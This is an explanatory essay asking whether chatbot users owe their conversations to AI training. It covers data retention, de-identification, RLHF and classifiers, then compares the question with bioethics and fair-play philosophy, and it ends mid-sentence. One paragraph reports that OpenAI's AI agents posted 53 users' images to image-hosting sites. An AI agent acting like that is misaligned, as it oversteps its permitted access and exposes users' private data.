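# Is there a duty to contribute personal interactions to AI training and alignment?

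## What are users being asked to contribute, and how is it used?

Personal interactions are whatever a person types, says, uploads or rates while using an AI system, together with the system's replies. A duty to contribute them to AI training and alignment would be a moral requirement to let others use them for those purposes, so that refusing without good reason would be wrong and not just ungenerous. Some bioethicists hold that patients have a similar duty to share their data if they benefit from a learning health system, which routinely studies its own care and records in order to improve. Chatbot users seem to be in a similar position, because companies improve the systems people use partly by studying earlier conversations.

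In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) coded 28 policy documents from six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, though Amazon's written policies had so little detail on this that the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its chatbot.

### One conversation, followed into training

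Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her father, who has just been diagnosed with Parkinson's disease. She gives his age and the small town where he lives, uploads a photograph of the specialist's letter, lists his medicines and asks what dose of one of them would be dangerous. Later she asks how to bring up his care with her brother, who has not visited in a year. She finds one reply glib and presses the thumbs-down button. She has a personal account and has left the training setting on.

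Companies first store the conversation, for periods that vary. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of five years, in de-identified form, for users of its chatbot Claude who allow training. For those who don't, the normal period is 30 days. Google's Gemini deletes chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. But according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps chats reviewed by humans for up to three years, even if the user deletes their copy. King and colleagues listed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely as of May 2025.

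Before training, AI companies try to remove information that identifies the user. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first removes account details, then runs a version of its Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI built that filter from its own language models to detect and mask personal information in training data (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic similarly unlinks chats from user IDs and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

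Names and phone numbers are easier to remove from conversations than other identifying details. Neighbors may recognize a man without his name if a conversation mentions his age, his small town, his disease and a son who stays away. King and colleagues point out that a conversation may reveal not just that someone has HIV, as a bare record would, but that they got it through intravenous drug use. They conclude that removing identifiers reduces some risks but that this one remains. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the filters work. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, who led the study, complained of "very little transparency" about what companies remove.

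Uploads raise the same difficulty. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. OpenAI said it could not trace the images to accounts, which suggests that the first stage of its procedure had worked. It would not say whether the images showed real people.

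People may also read the conversations. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to open users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google disconnects a subset of Gemini chats from users' accounts and sends them to reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms. The reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Disconnecting a chat from an account does not always prevent the user from being identified. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user.

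### What training does with it

A language model is a very large set of numbers that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, often a common word or part of a longer one. Training adjusts those numbers. A program feeds in some text, checks the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes an error. The error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls toward zero. The program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

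Anthropic divides training into two broad steps. In pre-training, the model learns language patterns and basic facts about the world from a wide range of material. In post-training, Anthropic trains the model to follow instructions, give useful answers and avoid harmful ones. The company may use the same material at more than one stage, and again for later models.

Developers could use the woman's conversation in post-training as an example for the model to imitate. This is called fine-tuning, and it uses much the same arithmetic as pre-training, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers would pair her question about her brother with a good answer, either the chatbot's own or one that a reviewer wrote, and training would make the model more likely to give answers of that kind.

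Her thumbs-down is a different kind of contribution. It provides preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for cases where people can recognize a better answer more easily than they can write one. The model produces several replies to the same prompt, and people judge them. In the usual version, developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for A means a probability of about 88 percent. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. A single thumbs-down rates one reply without comparing it to another, so developers have to adapt the method, for instance by training the reward model on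 individual ratings of good or bad.

Rating a response also shares more than the user's opinion of it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user submits a rating, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that after a rating, the whole conversation may be used for training even if the user has opted out. The woman meant to complain about a glib sentence, but she may also have shared information about her father's medicines.

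The conversation could also help train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Her question about a dangerous dose might come from a worried daughter or from someone planning a poisoning, and a classifier trained on few conversations like hers will raise false alarms. Once a reviewer has labeled her chat as harmless, it becomes an example of what the classifier should let through.

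Anthropic says that models do not store text as a database does, but it also describes steps to make a model less likely to reproduce its training data, so there is some risk that a model could repeat part of a user's conversation. If the user turns off the training setting or deletes the chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training runs, but it still influences models already trained and runs already under way.

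### Capability, alignment and monitoring

These techniques serve different purposes, and the moral case for contributing may depend on the purpose. One purpose is capability, which means making the model better at tasks such as explaining how two medicines interact. Another is alignment, which means making the system avoid harm and pursue what its users and society have reason to want. A model can contain a great deal of information about Parkinson's disease and still flatter the woman or leave out how uncertain its answers are. A third purpose is monitoring, in which the company checks people's use of the system for fraud, abuse and other misuse, and which need not change the chatbot at all.

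Capability and alignment are hard to separate in practice. A reviewer who rewrites the reply about dosage may correct a fact and add a candid warning in the same edit. The privacy settings do not separate them either. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists accuracy, general capabilities and safety together as the benefits of sharing content, and one setting covers all three. A user who wants to help make AI safer, but does not want to help a company build a stronger product, cannot limit her data to safety work. Anyone who argues for a duty to contribute on safety grounds must therefore justify the other uses too, or ask companies to let users choose between them.

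Monitoring, by contrast, often goes ahead whatever the user chooses. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that chats flagged by its safety classifiers may still be used to improve its internal safety models when the training setting is off. OpenAI makes a similar exception for Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive work. It may use those sessions to improve its models and strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the user has opted out. A company can also monitor for misuse without claiming everyone's conversations as training material. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI is testing a system meant to spot patterns of misuse without retaining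 customers' data.

### How companies put the request

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask users of its consumer plans for their chats and coding sessions. The company's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) tells users that taking part will "help us improve model safety" by making Anthropic's systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It says they will also help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, "ultimately leading to better models for all users." MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that the switch in the accompanying pop-up was labeled "You can help improve Claude".

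OpenAI calls its setting "Improve the model for everyone", but it also appeals to self-interest by telling users that shared content makes its models better at solving their specific problems. Google also uses the phrase "for everyone" when it explains why people review Gemini chats. The largest claim appeared in the policy revision accompanying Anthropic's notice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, found that the revision cited a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society.

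Anthropic's notice and OpenAI's setting both invite users to help and leave the choice to them. Neither asserts a duty or implies that a person who declines has treated anybody unfairly. Some of the companies' other advice is in tension with such a duty. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used, Google gives a similar warning about confidential material, and Anthropic encourages users not to process personal data with its products at all. Even if users owed their conversations, these warnings would let them withhold much of what makes a conversation about a sick father worth learning from.

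### Four claims and one argument

There are several possible claims between "this would help everyone" and "you owe it". The weakest is that contributing is permissible, meaning that the woman does nothing wrong if she lets the company use her chat. Even this needs some defense, because half of what she typed is about her father and brother, and nobody asked their permission. A stronger claim is that contributing is praiseworthy. Most people see giving blood this way, as good to do but not wrong to skip.

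A duty to contribute could be perfect or imperfect. Philosophers use "perfect" for duties that require a particular act, such as keeping a promise, and "imperfect" for duties that require people to pursue some end, such as helping those in need, but let them choose when and how. A perfect duty to contribute would require the user to share the Parkinson's conversation unless she had a good reason to withhold it. An imperfect duty would let her keep that conversation private and share her recipe questions, or perhaps do her share of good in some other way.

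The strongest claim is that the duty is enforceable, so that others may make a user fulfill it, for example by using her chats without asking. Many real duties are not enforceable. People ought to be grateful to those who help them, for example, but no one may force them to be. Companies' use of flagged chats against a user's stated preference is usually justified as protection from misuse. That justification does not depend on her owing anyone her data, even though the practice may look like enforcement of a duty.

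Showing that shared conversations do some good may establish that sharing them is praiseworthy. Showing that refusing is wrong requires a further reason, and showing that a company in particular may override the refusal requires another.

The argument under test aims at the third claim, and sometimes at the fourth. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Users benefit from a system that other people's data has improved.
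2. Improving the system needs wide participation.
3. Contributing costs each user little.
4. So users owe their data.

The first three lines are factual claims, and each is disputable. The woman with the sick father might contest the third, and the second may hold for only some kinds of improvement. But even if all three are true, the fourth does not follow, because no premise connects receiving a benefit with owing something in return. People often benefit from things they never asked for and owe nothing for, such as a neighbor's well-kept garden. The argument needs a moral principle that distinguishes the chatbot from the garden. It also needs an account of whether users owe the data to the company, to the people whose earlier conversations improved the system, or to those who will use it next. Bioethicists have tried to supply such a principle for patients.

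## Why are patients said to owe data to a learning health system?

In 2013 the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Nancy Kass, with Steven Goodman, Peter Pronovost, Sean Tunis and Tom Beauchamp, proposed that patients have an obligation to contribute to the learning that accompanies their care. They tried to explain why a patient who benefits from other people's records owes something in return, when someone who enjoys a neighbor's garden does not. Their framework appeared in *Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems*, a special issue of the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*.

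Suppose the father with Parkinson's disease attends a clinic in a learning health system. The clinic records each medicine he takes and each fall he has. Analysts compare his record with thousands of others and find that one of two common starting doses leads to fewer falls, so the clinic changes its usual prescription. The next patient benefits from the father's record, just as the father's first prescription reflected what the clinic had learned from earlier patients.

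### Research and ordinary care

American research ethics treats this kind of study very differently from ordinary care. In the 1970s, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors studied people who believed they were patients, federal rules began to require outside review and a proper consent process for most research, but they required nothing comparable for ordinary care. Whether an activity needs review and consent therefore depends largely on whether it counts as research, which the rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

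Faden and her colleagues argue that this definition no longer describes a separate activity. American hospitals must collect data systematically to keep their accreditation, and a learning health system is designed to produce knowledge that will help later patients. In childhood cancer care, for example, doctors already treat an extremely high proportion of patients under research protocols that many hospitals share.

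To illustrate the problem, Gardner's *The learning health care system and patients' consent to participation in research* describes a clinic that is considering phoning patients on a risky drug to ask about side effects. The clinic could call everyone without asking for consent. It could also call a randomly chosen half, compare the two groups after six months and learn far more about whether the calls are worth making. Gardner writes that this would still count as quality improvement, and would not need consent, if the clinic used the result only to improve its own practice. But if it wanted to publish the result so that other clinics could learn from it, the same calls would become research and the clinic would need patients' consent.

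Faden and her colleagues also cite a real case, a program led by Pronovost to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. They credit it with saving thousands of lives, yet worries about research oversight almost halted its expansion. They think the present rules protect patients too much from harmless research and too little from ordinary treatments that nobody has properly tested.

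Other bioethicists want to keep research and care apart. *Fit for Purpose* (Morain, Kass and Faden, 2025) quotes Miller and Rosenstein's argument for doing so. In ordinary care, the patient wants to get well and the doctor wants to help, so their interests converge. Researchers mainly want to answer questions about groups of patients, and what is good for the study may not be good for the person in it. Franklin Miller also wrote one of the 2013 commentaries, with Emily Largent and Steven Joffe. The worry is serious when a study changes someone's treatment. It is weaker for a review of records after treatment ends, although even then the hospital and the patient may want different things from the results.

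### Three goals and seven obligations

Faden and her colleagues give three reasons for building learning health systems. The first is justice, which they think requires at least that present and future generations can get adequate care without undue financial burden. The second is the quality of care. They cite estimates that American adults receive only about half of the treatments that guidelines recommend, and that medical mistakes kill several hundred thousand people each year. The third is economic well-being, which rising health costs threaten for both families and the country. By one estimate, up to 30 percent of health spending is waste. They consider each reason independent, so a reader who rejects their account of justice could still accept the framework for the sake of better care.

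All of these reasons hold only if learning helps. The Incidental Economist's *The learning health care system* quotes a related article in which Faden, Beauchamp and Kass call learning "morally essential, not morally optional" for a health system. They say this claim rests on empirical assumptions, including that nobody can secure a just health system without a continuous commitment to improving its quality and efficiency.

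The framework consists of seven obligations. In the table, "payers" are insurers and others who pay for care, and "purchasers" are those who buy coverage, such as employers.

| Obligation | Who bears it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Respect patients' rights and dignity | Clinicians, researchers, administrators, payers, purchasers | Checking whether a study takes away choices that patients value |
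| Respect clinicians' judgment | Researchers, administrators, payers, purchasers | Checking whether a study stops clinicians from acting on good grounds |
| Give each patient optimal care | Clinicians, administrators, payers, purchasers, and researchers who also treat the patients | Comparing the patient's likely clinical benefit with and without the study |
| Avoid nonclinical risks and burdens | Clinicians, researchers, administrators, payers, purchasers | Protecting privacy, finances, reputation and time |
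| Address unjust inequalities | Clinicians, researchers, administrators, payers, purchasers | Keeping burdens off disadvantaged patients and directing studies toward their needs |
| Learn continuously | Clinicians, researchers, administrators, payers, purchasers | Running sound studies and feeding what they find back into care |
| Contribute to the common purpose of improving care | Patients, and sometimes their families or surrogates | Taking part in suitable learning activities |

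Medical and research ethics already included versions of the duties to respect patients, defer to clinicians, give good care and avoid imposing other burdens. Faden and her colleagues interpret some of these duties more loosely than usual. They argue that respecting autonomy mainly means letting people shape their lives by their own values. Few patients have values at stake in how often a hospital repeats a simple blood test, so the hospital may study this without violating anybody's autonomy. A doctor's judgment likewise deserves less deference when little evidence supports it, as in the choice of a first drug for high blood pressure.

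The duties to address inequality and to learn continuously require more of institutions than older codes did. Besides sparing poor patients the burdens of research, hospitals should look for ways to stop staff from treating people in a sickle-cell crisis, many of them young African Americans, as drug seekers when they ask for pain relief. The duty to learn also applies to private hospitals, doctors in private practice and drug companies, because those who provide and pay for care control the information that everyone needs.

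Faden and her colleagues do not rank the seven obligations. When two conflict, those running a study must show that one matters more in that case or find a way to partly satisfy both.

### The patient's obligation

Faden and her colleagues argue that patients have a duty to help researchers learn, contrary to the assumption in traditional research ethics. They base this duty on two grounds, which they call common purpose and reciprocity.

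The norm of common purpose resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of the common good, which governs matters that affect everyone's interests. Everyone has an interest in a health system that provides good, affordable care, and no one can secure such a system alone. Faden and her colleagues conclude that patients share in the task of pursuing it. The norm is central to their proposal, which Faden, Kass and Beauchamp later called the Common Purpose Framework, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

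A shared interest doesn't by itself create a duty for each person, though. Everyone in a town may have an interest in a new bridge without each resident having to help build it. Reciprocity is meant to explain why patients do have a duty to contribute. People become patients at different times, mostly as strangers to one another, and each benefits from what the system learned from earlier patients. Faden and her colleagues hold that each should make an appropriate and proportional return by sharing the burdens that produce the benefit. They quote David Hume: "I receive the benefits of society, and therefore ought to promote its interest."

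The line comes from Hume's essay on suicide, where he uses it to argue for limits on what people owe. He asks whether someone who withdraws from society altogether can still have such duties, and he denies that anyone must do society a small good if it means great harm to himself. Both limits are consistent with the framework, which binds people only while they are patients and does not require them to accept serious risks.

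Reciprocity also suggests that the patient owes other patients, because they contributed the records the hospital holds. The father can't repay the people whose falls improved his prescription, so he contributes his own data for future patients instead. Earlier writers had used similar reasoning, especially about free riding, to defend a duty to take part in medical research. Faden and her colleagues ask for much more pervasive participation, but mostly in much less demanding activities.

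They also claim that the system cannot reach its goals efficiently without near-universal participation. Whether it needs that many patients depends on what it is trying to learn. Suppose a hospital network wants to know, to within a tenth of a percentage point, how often a common drug causes a complication that affects about 1 percent of patients. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of patients. With p at 0.01 and a margin of 0.001, n is about 38,000. A network with a million patients on the drug could leave most of them out. The father's record would matter much more if he had a rare form of Parkinson's, or if doctors wanted to know how the drug affects people his age who take the same other medicines.

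The network can safely leave people out only if they are chosen at random. If patients remove themselves, those who remain may be healthier, richer or more trusting than those who left, and adding more patients of the same kind does not correct this bias. For rare conditions and small groups, the network may need almost everyone. For common conditions, it needs only a sample that refusals have not skewed.

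### Why paying is not enough

Faden and her colleagues hold that patients cannot meet their obligation to take part with any amount of money, whether through hospital fees, taxes or charitable gifts. The system needs continuous access to information about as many patients as possible, and money cannot supply the missing facts about how a particular patient fared.

This reply depends heavily on the claim about participation. Reciprocity alone would not rule out repaying with money, since people return benefits in many forms. A patient who pays for a new study of Parkinson's disease may do more for later patients than one who adds his record to a million similar ones. If the system could learn as much from a sample of patients' records, it is hard to see why a generous donor would still owe his. The argument works better against the ordinary patient who says his fee has settled his debt. The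 fee pays the hospital for its services, but earlier patients, whose records improved those services, receive none of it.

### What patients do and do not have to join

The obligation covers only some studies. Faden and her colleagues say that patients probably must let their information go into a registry, a standing database of people with a certain condition or treatment. They probably must also allow reviews of their medical records once the hospital has removed identifying details, and answer questions from staff about their experience of care. Patients do not have to join a randomized trial of a new device, in which chance decides who gets the device, because it might leave them worse off than ordinary care would. If patients volunteer, the researchers must make sure they understand that they are under no obligation.

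Even the low-risk activities are obligatory only if they are reasonably likely to improve the quality of care and the institution has appropriate data security. In 2013 Faden and her colleagues thought some integrated health systems probably met both conditions, because they had secure electronic records and could change local practice in direct response to what they learned. If the father's hospital never used the records it collected, or stored them carelessly, he would not owe them.

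Patients have a duty to take part in activities that can ethically go ahead without their express consent, but only a duty to consider taking part in those that need it. The stronger duty is close to an enforceable one, because Faden and her colleagues make participation a condition of being a patient in a learning health system. But on their account, a hospital may review records without asking because the review has so little effect on patients' rights and interests. What patients owe others would not be enough by itself to permit it.

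Patients' duty to participate also applies only to activities that respect the framework's other obligations, so institutions must do most of the work. Before a hospital studies its patients' records, it has to consider whether the risks will fall mainly on disadvantaged people and whether the study is sound enough to produce useful knowledge. It should tell patients repeatedly that learning is continuous and give concrete examples of how it has improved care. It should list current studies on its website and explain who oversees them, how it keeps records confidential and what resulted from earlier studies. If a study might lower the quality of a patient's care or add burdens beyond the usual ones, the hospital must inform the patient and ask for consent.

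This makes the argument different from a simple claim that people who benefit must give. A hospital could not take the last line of the table and ignore the rest. It is less clear what happens when an institution meets only some of its obligations. Faden and her colleagues judge activities one at a time, and a hospital could run a harmless and useful study of records while doing nothing about how it treats its poorer patients. The neglect would be wrong under the framework, but the framework doesn't settle whether those patients would still owe their records.

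### Where the limits should be

In the sharpest of the early replies, *The Unbelievable Rightness of Being in Clinical Trials*, Menikoff (2013) agreed with much of the framework and thought it matched the US health department's own ideas for reform. But he pointed out that people in randomized trials lack the main ethical protection other patients have, the requirement that everything done to them be in their best interests, which is why researchers ask for their consent. As he read the framework, it would drop the consent requirement for a significant range of trials.

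The 2013 examples do not rule out his reading. They put reviews of records on one side and trials of new devices on the other, but many trials fall between the two, such as one that randomly assigns people with high blood pressure to one of two standard drugs. Gardner similarly complained that the framework included no method for separating low-risk studies from riskier ones, and no rule on whether people who object to any research use of their records could opt out.

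Steel (2022), in *Compulsory Research in Learning Health Care*, criticizes the framework from the opposite side, arguing that a learning health system may require patients to join some studies that carry more than minimal risk. The system would enforce this only by withholding care outside the study, so a patient who refused would have to go elsewhere or do without. Steel thinks this violates no one's rights. Health systems already ration care by declining to offer treatments that cost too much for the good they do, and he regards offering a treatment only within a study as similar. His argument is weakest where patients have nowhere else to go. A man with Parkinson's in a small town may have only one specialist within reach, which leaves him little real choice about joining a study.

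The journal published three replies to Steel. Schaefer and Muralidharan (2022), in *Necessity, Rights, and Rationing in Compulsory Research*, accepted that compulsion could be permissible in theory, even above minimal risk, but only where it was necessary. They also considered it a rights violation on its face, so it needed a stronger justification than an analogy with rationing. Wendler and Sullivan (2022), in *Setting Risk Limits and Ensuring Fairness in Learning Health Care*, found Steel's case compelling in principle but thought existing institutions were unlikely to apply such a rule fairly. Wendler and Christine Grady had also written one of the 2013 commentaries, on making the transition to a learning health system.

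In the remaining reply, *Learning Health Care and the Obligation to Participate in Research* (2022), Faden and Kass objected to Steel's description of their view as limited to minimal-risk research. They wrote that the most important consideration is how much risk and burden a study adds to ordinary care, and that it also matters whether the study affects choices that involve patients' values. In *Learning Health Systems, Informed Consent, and Respect for Persons* (2022), the journal's editor summed up their position by saying that research can be compulsory, "but not often".

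Faden and Kass have since developed these two tests with Stephanie Morain, a colleague at Johns Hopkins. The difference between total and added risk matters most for very sick patients. A premature baby in intensive care is in danger with or without research. A trial that compares two humidity levels for incubators, both in common use, may add little to that danger. US rules allow an ethics board to waive consent only if, among other requirements, the research involves no more than minimal risk. A board that counts the danger from the baby's condition will conclude that the trial is too risky for a waiver. Morain and colleagues want boards to count only the risk that participation adds. They acknowledge that added risk is hard to define when patients may die whichever treatment they get.

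Their test for autonomy is whether a study removes a decision that patients could otherwise have made and that would have mattered to them. Patients don't usually decide how many nurses work on a ward, so a trial of staffing levels takes no decision away, even though staffing may affect their health. A trial that assigns patients to surgery or physical therapy does take away a decision that many of them would care about. Their example of a choice that may matter less to patients is between two statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Under these tests, studies that only observe ordinary care would need little oversight, and boards would judge randomized trials case by case.

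This partly answers Menikoff, since the trials most likely to sacrifice a patient's interests or preferences would still need consent. But in the statin trial, a board would decide on patients' behalf that the choice of drug was not important to them, and some patients might disagree.

### Do health systems hold up their end?

In 2018 Kass and Faden argued that research ethics relied too heavily on the consent form, having expressed respect for patients "almost entirely through the requirement of informed consent" (quoted in *Genomic testing in healthcare*). They also called for engagement (involving patients in the system's learning activities), transparency (telling patients about those activities) and accountability (putting what the system learns into practice). Morain explained in Clinical Research News' *Pragmatic Clinical Trials Need Their Own Set Of Rules* (2021) that these practices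 matter especially when researchers cannot feasibly get consent in advance. For instance, a health system might ask its patients as a group which kinds of trial it should put first.

*Patient Perspectives on the Learning Health System*, by Kelley, James and colleagues, reports on focus groups about research on standard medical practices. The patients saw this research as separate from their usual care, wanted information about it and in most cases expected to give individual consent. One of the researchers, Joffe, had written one of the 2013 commentaries with Largent and Miller. Focus groups can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that patients may continue to make the distinction between research and care that Faden and her colleagues want to eliminate.

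Accountability may be harder to achieve than engagement or transparency. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had set a goal that accurate and up-to-date information would support 90 percent of clinical decisions by 2020. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, and co-authors including Faden and Kass reported little progress in *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems* (2023). Reviews had found only a handful of American institutions that studied their own care in this way, mostly on a small scale, and few had deliberate procedures for changing care in response to what they learned.

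That finding complicates the case for the patient's obligation, which applies only when an activity is reasonably likely to improve care. If most health systems rarely act on what they learn, most American patients may not yet owe them much under the framework. Morain and colleagues say they have heard two main responses over the years. One is that learning health care does not exist, and the other is that departing from federal rules is too risky for hospitals without further guidance.

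Califf and colleagues also noticed that the framework's list of institutions had become too short. Insurers, data brokers and makers of health apps now gather much of the data, often for profit, and most of them never treat patients. Earlier work on the ethics of learning had said little about such companies, and Califf and colleagues complained that nobody had clearly set out what those who benefit from access to the data owe in return. A patient who gives his record to a clinic can expect something back in his own care or a neighbor's, but it is less obvious what he gets back when the clinic sells the record to a broker.

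### Whose obligation is it?

*What makes public health studies ethical?* proposes a framework for public health that has much in common with that of Faden and her colleagues, and it also rejects a sharp line between research and practice. But it appeals to solidarity and interdependence within a community, whereas Faden and her colleagues appeal to the obligations of individual patients. Solidarity gives a community a reason to build a system that uses everyone's records well, even if nobody has shown that each patient owes something in return for a benefit. It is also less useful for criticizing an individual patient who declines to contribute.

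Americans are divided on whether individuals have this obligation. For *Do people have an ethical obligation to share their health information?*, Raj, De Vries and colleagues (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of adults in May 2019 and analyzed 2,069 complete responses. About half said it was "not true" that people have an ethical obligation to allow the use of their health information for research. The other half includes everyone who called the statement somewhat true, fairly true or very true, so the share who firmly believe in the duty may be much smaller. Respondents were also much more comfortable with university researchers using their information if it did not identify them. On a scale from 1 to 4, average comfort was 2.92 for de-identified information and 1.95 for identified.

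A survey can show what is associated with believing in a duty, but not whether the duty exists. After adjusting for other factors, Raj and colleagues found that people who trusted the health system and people who trusted their care providers were significantly more likely to accept the obligation, with odds ratios of 1.48 and 1.58 respectively. The association with general altruism was weaker, at 1.22, and not statistically significant. People may accept the duty because they trust the system, or they may be inclined both to think well of institutions and to feel they owe institutions something.

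## Does benefiting from other people's contributions create a duty to contribute?

The reciprocity that Faden and her colleagues appeal to is close to an older idea in political philosophy, the principle of fair play. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart stated it in 1955 while discussing why citizens should obey the law. He held that when people run something together under rules that limit what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. In his view, people owe this obedience to one another, even though officials may enforce the rules.

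In 1964 John Rawls set out the conditions more fully. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone involved, and need the cooperation of all or nearly all of them. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person. It must also be possible to shirk and still benefit, so long as most other people do their part. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do her share.

If this principle is sound and applies to chatbots, it explains how a benefit can create an obligation, which is the step missing from the argument that users owe their data. It also suggests that the obligation is to the people whose conversations improved the system, whatever users may owe the company.

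Robert Nozick thought that benefiting from other people's contributions could not create a duty to contribute. In 1974 he imagined a neighborhood whose residents find a public address system and decide to use it for entertainment. Each of the 365 adults gets a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident has sometimes opened his window to listen. When his turn comes after 138 days, he would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day to them. Nozick concluded that he may refuse, because people cannot give others benefits they didn't ask for and then demand something in return.

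### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving one

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, replied that Nozick had overlooked the word "accepted". Rawls's principle applies only to people who accept a benefit, and the resident with the open window has merely received one. Simmons illustrates the difference with Jones, who angrily refuses to help his neighbors dig a public well. After they dig it without him, he takes water home every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones seems to owe a share of the work even though he never agreed to anything.

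On Simmons's account, a person accepts a benefit by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. Acceptance is easiest to recognize with "readily available" benefits, which people can easily avoid, as with the well. People cannot avoid "open" benefits, such as police patrols or clean air, without considerable inconvenience. Someone accepts an open benefit only if she thinks it is worth the burden of contributing, does not regard it as forced on her and understands that a cooperative scheme provides it. Simmons doubts that most citizens meet these conditions, so he thinks fair play explains few if any obligations to obey the law.

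This implies that someone can look like a free rider and still have no duty to contribute, which many people will dislike. Simmons imagines Willie, who enjoys his tidy neighborhood but won't spend his weekends on the communal yard work that keeps it tidy. His neighbors would call him a free rider, but Simmons argues that he owes no more than Sam, a salesman who works in the neighborhood all day and enjoys it just as much, and whom nobody would expect to rake leaves.

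A person who subscribes to a chatbot is more like Jones than Willie, because she sought it out and could stop using it tomorrow. The same is true of the woman who asked about her father's Parkinson's disease, even if her account is free. Both have accepted a benefit, but it is less clear that they have accepted it from other users. Simmons observes that citizens commonly think they buy public services from the government with their taxes, and he considers this attitude inconsistent with accepting those services as the fruits of other citizens' cooperation. A subscriber has even more reason to think she bought her chatbot. Simmons also holds that no cooperative scheme exists where people have no common plan and no awareness of cooperating. Users who have read the label "Improve the model for everyone" have at least some indication that other people's conversations helped, but many users may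 never have seen it.

An employee whose company has added an AI assistant to its email program is closer to Nozick's resident, as is someone who uses a search engine and finds an AI-written summary above the results. Nozick thought a person who won't join a street-sweeping scheme may still enjoy the clean street, and the person searching may likewise read the summary without contributing. If she then asks the search engine's chatbot several questions, though, she is seeking the benefit, and her position is more like the subscriber's.

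### Can people owe something for benefits they never accepted?

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that people can owe a contribution toward some goods even if they never chose to receive them. He points out that all of Nozick's examples involve things of little value. People can do without public jokes, but everyone needs physical security and protection from a hostile environment. Klosko calls such goods "presumptively beneficial." In his view, people can owe a contribution toward them only if the goods are worth that contribution to each person and the scheme divides its burdens fairly. When a good is merely desirable, he thinks people keep their usual right to decide whether to join. When providers can keep people out, as they can from a well, only those who seek the good owe anything for it.

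A chatbot is a desirable good that its maker can withhold from anyone, so on Klosko's account the employee and the person searching owe nothing for it. Everyone would receive protection from dangerous AI systems, including people who never use AI, so the fair play argument may be stronger for alignment than for capability. But it would apply only if contributing conversations provided that protection, and even then it would be hard to explain why only users should bear the burden.

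Klosko has since considered whether people may choose how to repay. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025), he discusses a guest who wants to play the cello at a potluck supper instead of bringing a dish. The organizers can accept or refuse her offer, and if they refuse, she can stay home. He then considers Alicia, who is drafted for two years of military service but would rather make documentaries about the army. Klosko thinks she must serve, because her country cannot do without defense, which might collapse if everyone chose their own contribution. People are also biased judges of what they owe, but so are those who demand contributions, so he wants a democratic procedure to settle what each person must do. A company that designs its own privacy settings has not followed such a procedure. Its chatbot is more like the potluck, and by offering an opt-out the company has already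 agreed to serve people who contribute no data.

Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, goes further than Klosko and argues that accepting a benefit is not what makes free riding unfair. His example is someone who rides a bus without paying, on a system that trusts passengers to buy tickets. Almost everyone agrees that she acts unfairly. Cullity concludes that this is because she depends on other people's willingness to pay and is unwilling to pay herself. He rules out two other explanations. One is that she means to enjoy the ride, but honest passengers mean to do that too. The other is that she planned to ride without paying, but she may have boarded expecting to pay a conductor and changed her mind when none came.

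But the same is true of some people who never sought a benefit. Cullity describes a lake where pollution from fishing boats has begun to reduce the catch. All the fishermen but one agree to stop polluting and to help clean up the lake. The other fisherman carries on as before and tells the rest to find another lake if they don't want to benefit him. Cullity thinks he acts unfairly for the same reason as the fare dodger.

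This view needs some way to rule out Nozick's cases. Cullity's own version of them involves elves who repair a man's shoes overnight, without being asked, and leave a bill. According to Cullity, it is unfair to refuse what a scheme requires in return for its benefits if three conditions hold:

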